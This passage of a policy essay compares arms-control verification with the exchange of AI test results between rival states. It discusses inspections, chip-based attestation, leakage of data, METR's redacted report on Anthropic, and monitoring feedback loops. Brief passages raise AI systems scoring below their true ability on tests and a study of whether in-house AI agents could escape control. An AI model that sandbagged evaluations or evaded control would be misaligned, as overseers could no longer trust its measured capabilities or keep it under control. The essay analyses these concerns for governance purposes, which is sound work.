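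Testing after release can also discourage states from lying about models that are still secret. Suppose a state reports a score of 40 for an unreleased model, and the developer puts the model on sale six months later. If the rival's testers then get 60, they have good grounds to ask for an explanation. The providing state might answer that the developer improved the model in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change models between outside testing and release, which is another reason to require them to keep the tested version. Testing after release happens too late to prevent surprise, and it can't be done on a model that the owner uses only internally.

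### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments already test models together. Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China and Russia were not among the founders. In the network's first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from the American company Meta, on academic knowledge, on whether its answers strayed from a supplied text, and on performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

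That finding resembles the problem with Nevada and Kazakhstan, in that two competent teams can measure the same thing and get different numbers because of local conditions. It is useful for friendly states to learn this together before anyone bases an accusation on such a difference. But the exercise could not test anyone's honesty, because all the institutes had the same model and no reason to misreport its score.

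Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a case of technical cooperation between enemies. They conclude that research on verifying AI agreements may be one of the most suitable areas for such cooperation. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers are less suitable because the tests can contain secrets.

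In an AI version of the 1988 experiment, the two countries could supplement the trial exchange of records on a downloadable model with visits. An American team would test a Chinese model in a Chinese data centre, under whatever rules the hosts imposed, then repeat the test at home on its own copy. A Chinese team would do the same with an American model. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the conditions of the visit had distorted the measurement. Once the results matched, both countries would have more reason to trust the same procedure on a model that only the host possessed.

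This would cost less than exploding two nuclear weapons, and the governments could do it without agreeing on any limit. However, neither would learn from it what the other's best model can do.

### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators can examine a model before its release if the company allows it. But Scher and Thiergart point out that such testing relies almost entirely on trusting the developer to act in good faith. The company decides which model to provide, how long the testers have, and whether they can adjust the model or only send it questions.

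A rival government would want its own people there, or at least some it had helped to choose. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that in 95 per cent of the inspection arrangements under two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other. Under treaties with more members, international organisations supplied inspectors in nearly half of the arrangements. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and monitored what left it.

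AI inspectors would have a harder job than those at Votkinsk, since an employee can copy a model over a network without anything passing through a gate. They could still watch the whole test, choose the tasks on the day, and ask engineers how the tested model differed from the one in daily use. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that governments could arrange this kind of observation within a year. They warned that it would be difficult to give inspectors enough access to be sure of the model without exposing its secrets, a problem that needs its own rules.

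Governments may also struggle to find inspectors. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers on the most advanced AI systems may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A treaty organisation could borrow experts for a few weeks at a time, but many would come from the companies under inspection or their competitors.

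Despite these problems, inspections can cover models that the public has never seen, which tests of released models cannot. But inspectors can examine such a model only if somebody shows it to them.

### Proving which model took the test

Computer hardware could provide some of the assurance that inspectors provide in person. The method starts with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in a model's files gives a completely different hash, but nobody can work out the model from the hash. The test would then run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The steps would be roughly these:

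1. Both states approve the test program and record its hash.
2. The protected part of the chip loads the program and the model, and calculates the hash of each.
3. It runs the test and signs a statement containing the two hashes and the score, using a secret key stored in the chip.
4. The receiving state checks the signature and compares the program's hash with the approved one.
5. Later, the chips that serve the model to users report its hash in the same way, and the receiving state checks that it has not changed.

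If everything works, the receiving state knows that a particular program gave a particular score to a particular model, without having seen the model. The providing state need not have seen the test answers. This would be stronger evidence than a telemetry tape in one respect, because an American analyst had to infer that a tape was genuine from whatever the ships and radars had recorded.

The weak point is the key, because a state that extracted it from one chip could sign any result it liked. The chip would be in that state's own data centre, where its engineers could take it apart. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design this feature of its chips to withstand advanced physical attacks. They add that chips have not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident that they are secure against governments. China might reasonably doubt an American company's chips anyway,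 and the United States would doubt Chinese ones.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that proof of this kind was one to four years away. They were unsure whether existing chips could be made secure enough, and it could take longer if states needed new ones. Until then, a state could supplement the signatures by rerunning part of the test in a data centre that both sides trusted. If a state invented the logs for 20 of 500 attempts, rerunning 30 attempts chosen at random would include at least one of the false ones about 71 per cent of the time. But the two states would first have to build such a data centre, and the model's owner would have to bring the model there.

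A hardware proof also doesn't show whether the test was good, and a system may score below its true ability on any test. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has adequately elicited the abilities of a sufficiently advanced system.

### Models that nobody declares

These checks, like the lottery, cover only the models that a state registers. The Soviet Union could not have kept a new long-range missile off such a register, because the United States would have seen many of the missile's 20 or so test flights even without the Iranian posts.

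A powerful model might be detectable once people used it. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for sudden economic gains or unusually rapid automation. They admit that two important uses, hacking and developing more AI, would be hard to spot. These are also the uses that would give a government the most reason to keep a model secret.

The remaining way to detect a secret model is through the people who trained it. Training a leading model takes a large staff, and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart propose that states protect whistleblowers, for example by guaranteeing them asylum, and let international inspectors interview AI engineers in neutral places. They judge that states could start both measures within a year, since neither needs new technology. But an engineer in an authoritarian country would still take an enormous risk by speaking up, and a lack of reports cannot prove that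 an innocent state has no secret model. Governments could accept this weakness in an exchange meant only to reduce surprise, but not under a binding limit on AI performance.

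## Limiting what the data give away

Any check that makes a shared result more believable also reveals other information to the receiving state. An inspector who watches an AI test can confirm the score, but will also see how the data centre works and perhaps what else it is used for. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this side effect is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

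### When openness prevents a deal

States often refuse to let each other inspect their factories and bases, even when inspections could ease fears of cheating and help end an arms race that is expensive for both. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because a deal has to meet two conditions. The monitoring state must have a good enough chance of catching its rival cheating, but what it learns must not give it such an advantage that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal.

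They express the need for detection as a formula. Without the discount they apply to future gains, it is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λ · G − k,

where λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, S is what the cheat loses if the deal collapses, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose that λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 35 to the cheat, a detection chance of 50 per cent is enough to deter it. If the weapon is worth 45, the monitoring state needs 75 per cent.

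Suppose that monitoring good enough to detect more than 60 per cent of secret efforts would also let the monitoring state learn how to defeat its rival. The two states can still limit the less valuable weapon, using monitoring that detects between 50 and 60 per cent. They cannot limit the more valuable one, even though both would be better off if they did.

A state may want to hide its own weakness. In the early 1930s British officials resisted inspections partly because inspectors would have discovered how little war material Britain had. France was counting on a British guarantee against German attack and might have stopped believing in it. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces because he feared that the United States would use the information to help overthrow him. Senior American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding banned weapons, which he no longer had. A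 government that refuses to share an AI test result might likewise be hiding a high score, a low one, or something unrelated to the score.

Negotiators can sometimes find a less revealing way to check compliance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any site connected with intermediate-range missiles at any time, then realised it could not accept its own terms, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Governments can therefore overestimate the danger of openness.

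### Why missiles were an easy case

The conflict between transparency and security is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute this to two features of the technology. If the military version looks like the civilian version, inspectors must look more closely to tell them apart. If the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely, a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

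States can usually cope with either of these problems alone. Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Warships have much in common with other vessels, but they are easy to recognise from a distance, so nobody has to inspect every shipyard. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone". They examined 24 military technologies and found almost no agreements on those in the dead zone, which include drones and cyber weapons.

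Long-range rockets after 1970 were in the easiest group. An attempt to freeze missile numbers in 1964 had failed largely because military and civilian rockets were still too similar. By the 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites, while rockets for civilian spacecraft stood above ground at launch centres that looked completely different.

By these criteria AI belongs in the dead zone, since the same model can debug a bank's software or look for ways to break into it. The telemetry precedent therefore comes from an unusually favourable technology. Exchanging test results avoids part of the difficulty, because a hacking test measures what a model can do whether a bank or an army is using it, so neither state has to prove that its model is civilian. But disclosure is still a risk for both states, because a weakness in a widely used model can expose everything that relies on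 it.

### What the missile treaties held back

The telemetry negotiators limited what the data revealed by dividing the flight into parts. START's exception allowing encryption covered only the front section after it had separated. Readings from a re-entry vehicle after separation had more to do with accuracy and how the vehicle behaved during descent, which would interest anyone designing a missile defence.

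New START went further. Its *Annex on Telemetric Information* barred the two states from exchanging telemetry under the treaty, even voluntarily, if it originated in re-entry vehicles or in other objects that the missile carried for delivery into the upper atmosphere or space. That wording seems to cover decoys as well.

Leaving out re-entry vehicle data was convenient, but it meant the exchange could do little to settle concerns about missile accuracy. In 1984, the Federation of American Scientists had worried more about improvements in accuracy than about throw-weight.

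START also restricted what the receiving state could do with the data. Under the Telemetry Protocol's annex *Releasability of Telemetric Information* (US Department of State), only the state that had provided the tapes and other telemetry data could release them to the public, unless the parties agreed otherwise. The receiving state could still show them to officials who needed them for work on the treaty.

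The ban on publication kept the recordings from third countries that might have learned something about building missiles. It gave little protection against the receiving state, whose intelligence agencies were best able to interpret the data, so a state that wanted to keep a measurement from its rival had to leave it out of the exchange.

New START applied a similar rule to visiting specialists. Each side could send up to 14 of them to the other's territory to learn how to use the playback equipment. They could not publicly disclose what they learned unless both governments consented.

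### What a test score reveals

AI test results may seem safer to share than telemetry. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker et al., 2023) argues that such results show what a model can do while revealing little about how its developer built it.

Bare scores contain far too little information for anyone to reconstruct the model from them. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, so it contains at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits. Sixty such scores contain at most about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up a trillion bytes at one byte per parameter.

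However, even a very small amount of information can be valuable. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked results could point competitors or malicious users towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. For example, a laboratory that has given up on a method after ten years of failed attempts might return to it after seeing a rival's high score.

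Scores also reveal who is ahead and where a system is vulnerable. Suppose a state uses an AI system to guard its networks and reports how often the system detects each of 20 kinds of attack. It detects 19 of them 95 per cent of the time and the other only 30 per cent. The average of about 92 per cent hides this weakness, but an attacker who sees the separate figures can choose the kind of attack the system usually misses and expect to go undetected 70 per cent of the time.

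The records needed to interpret a score give away much more than the score does.

| Part of the record | Why the receiving state wants it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | To judge how capable the system is | Who is ahead |
| Scores by subject | To know which dangers to prepare for | The system's weak points |
| Pass or fail on every attempt | To check averages and margins of error | Which tasks defeat the system |
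| Prompts and tools | To judge how hard the testers tried | Techniques that a rival can copy |
| Full logs | To rescore the answers | Solutions that a rival can use for training |

The last row may be the most serious. Developers can improve a model by training it on a stronger model's output, which they call distillation. In the earlier example, a test with 100 tasks and five long attempts at each produced 75 million words of logs. If the state with the better model handed these over, its rival could train on a large collection of worked solutions to difficult problems, whereas Russia could not use a Trident tape to make its own missiles fly better.

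The claim by Shoker and her co-authors therefore holds for a score but much less well for the complete record. Missile negotiators could separate the data that showed lifting power from the data that showed accuracy. In an AI test, the receiving state can use the same log to see how hard the testers tried and to learn which techniques worked.

A state that shares its test questions risks getting inflated scores back, because the other state's model may have been trained on them. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of the tasks in a test, but 30 of the 100 tasks were in its training data. If it passes all 30, and 28 of the other 70, it scores 58. A non-release rule like START's would help prevent accidents, such as a ministry posting the questions on a website from which developers collect text. It would not stop the other state from deliberately training on questions it had received in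 confidence. The state that wrote the test could detect this by keeping some questions back. A model that passes every shared task but only 40 per cent of the withheld ones was almost certainly trained on the shared ones.

### What government institutes can share

Thurnherr considers what the British and American AI institutes should tell the institutes of other countries in their international network. She asks whether the information includes a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable system or endanger national security. Her answers fall into three groups:

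- The institutes can share standards for testing and for managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- They should decide case by case about early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, and results for models that are already on the market.
- They should by default keep back results for unreleased models, access to those models, company secrets and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

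Thurnherr writes about an exchange among mostly friendly governments, so one between Washington and Beijing would presumably have to be more cautious. The "best practices for evaluating and testing" that Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange clearly belong in her first group. Results for unreleased models belong in the last, although a government hoping to avoid surprise would want those results most. Two rivals sharing only what is safe today would understand each other's tests better but learn little about each other's next models.

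An exchange between two states has one advantage over a network, which is a lower risk of leaks. If each of nine recipients has a 5 per cent chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. With a single recipient, it is 5 per cent. But in an exchange between rivals, that recipient is the government with the most reason to exploit the information.

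The institutes also have to keep the companies' trust. As Thurnherr points out, an institute without legal power to demand information depends on companies to volunteer it, and it may not know what to ask for. If it passes on too much, the companies may tell it less next time.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how one company handled this choice when nobody could compel it to disclose. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computation, staff numbers and AI use.

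METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the missing material was confidential and might help rival developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to list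 what was missing, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

The pattern partly supports Shoker and her co-authors. Anthropic let METR publish its estimate of how fast test scores were rising but held back evidence more closely related to how it improves its models. Readers needed that evidence to judge what the scores meant. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores, and outsiders cannot check how far the withheld evidence narrows that range.

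Companies do not always redact so heavily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of whether AI agents inside companies might escape control, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI held back nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it and did neither. The reviewers worked only from a report that Anthropic had written itself, so there was less to redact. Disclosure seems to become harder as outsiders see more of how a company makes progress, which is also what would tell them most about its next models.

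A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that reasons for not publishing material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

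Byrne was asking for roughly the arrangement in START's annex, under which officials could see data that the public could not. But under START, Washington and Moscow each had the other's telemetry tapes, so a state that published its rival's secrets could expect the rival to do the same. The committee has no data of its own to offer in exchange, so Anthropic could not retaliate in this way if the committee published its data.

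Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly against relying on confidential evidence. Cotra doubts that outside evaluators can yet "verify" companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies seldom make claims precise enough to check. If experts have to rely on judgment, others need to see the evidence to develop better standards. The same objection applies to having a neutral body see everything and announce only whether a state has complied, as Coe and Vaynman suggest for weapons. Such a body could be trusted to count warheads, but its verdict on an AI system would be much more a matter of opinion.

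### When companies own the data

A president who promised AI test results to a rival would need the companies' consent or a law that compelled them. The companies' fears would also differ from those of armed forces. An air force worries about what a foreign air force will learn, but Anthropic's stated concern was with other AI developers, which include its American competitors. A record that the US government sent to the Chinese government could leak to a company in California. A non-release rule for AI would therefore have to bar the receiving government from passing the data to any developer in any country. That would be difficult to police where the government and leading companies work closely together.

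Coe and Vaynman suggest that civilian ownership can make inspections less dangerous, because a private factory with no role in security contains fewer military secrets. This is less reassuring for AI, because some data centres may serve both customers and intelligence agencies. Vaynman and Volpe also point out that inspectors can steal trade secrets, and that a rival who profits from them may become stronger militarily.

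The commercial risk of sharing results also falls mostly on the company whose results are shared, while everyone benefits if sharing prevents a dangerous miscalculation. A government could make this fairer by requiring all its leading developers to share, so that none of them lost ground to a domestic competitor that didn't. It could also pay for the tests and the secure storage. Neither measure would protect the companies from foreign competitors, so they would still have reason to lobby against the agreement.

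### Daley's feedback loop

Better monitoring technology can make the problem worse. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new technologies do not always make arms control easier, because a state can use the same information to check an agreement and to gain a military advantage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) extends this argument to AI, using the example of an agreement between the United States and China under which each would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it.

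Daley expects the difficulties to feed on one another:

1. A state fears that its rival will learn too much from monitoring, so it restricts the data.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

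AI can speed up the analysis of the data. Software that detects a forbidden training run may also be used to work out when a company will finish its next model, based on power use, chip records and job advertisements. The monitored state has to consider what future software might extract from data its rival has stored.

The demand for stricter checks is partly political. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a scientific calculation. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

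Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Cryptographic proofs could do part of this. He also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating under agreed conditions, so that opponents cannot block an agreement by citing every trick they can imagine. He calls it conjecture that filtering would work against a hostile state, and he expects his proposals to slow the loop without breaking it.

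The argument is strongest for continuous monitoring of data centres, which produces a stream of information about chips, electricity and network traffic. A test score discloses much less. The providing state knows exactly what the record contains before sending it, and no foreign sensor stays in the building.

Repeated scores can reveal more than any single one. If a state reports time horizons of 8, 16 and 32 hours at three successive quarterly exchanges, its rival can guess that the next will be about 64. The rival may also learn which quarter brought a new model and which brought only small improvements. If it doubts a score, it may ask for logs, inspections or digitally signed records from the chips, which could reveal still more. Under an agreed ceiling on performance, opponents could portray every refusal as evidence of cheating. The pressure for more access should be weaker in an exchange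 meant only to reduce surprise, because a government can leave its doubts about a score unresolved.

Filtering is also easier for test results than for a working data centre. For the test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, the providing state could hand over a grid of 500 passes and fails that identifies each task only by number, subject and source. Analysts could use it to calculate the effect of extra attempts and the margin of error, and to see whether tasks from the same source passed or failed together. A joint team could examine the full logs of a few attempts, chosen at random, in a room where nobody could copy them. The receiving state would get no collection of solutions to train a model on. It would also have less evidence of how hard the testers had tried, because most of that evidence is in the logs.
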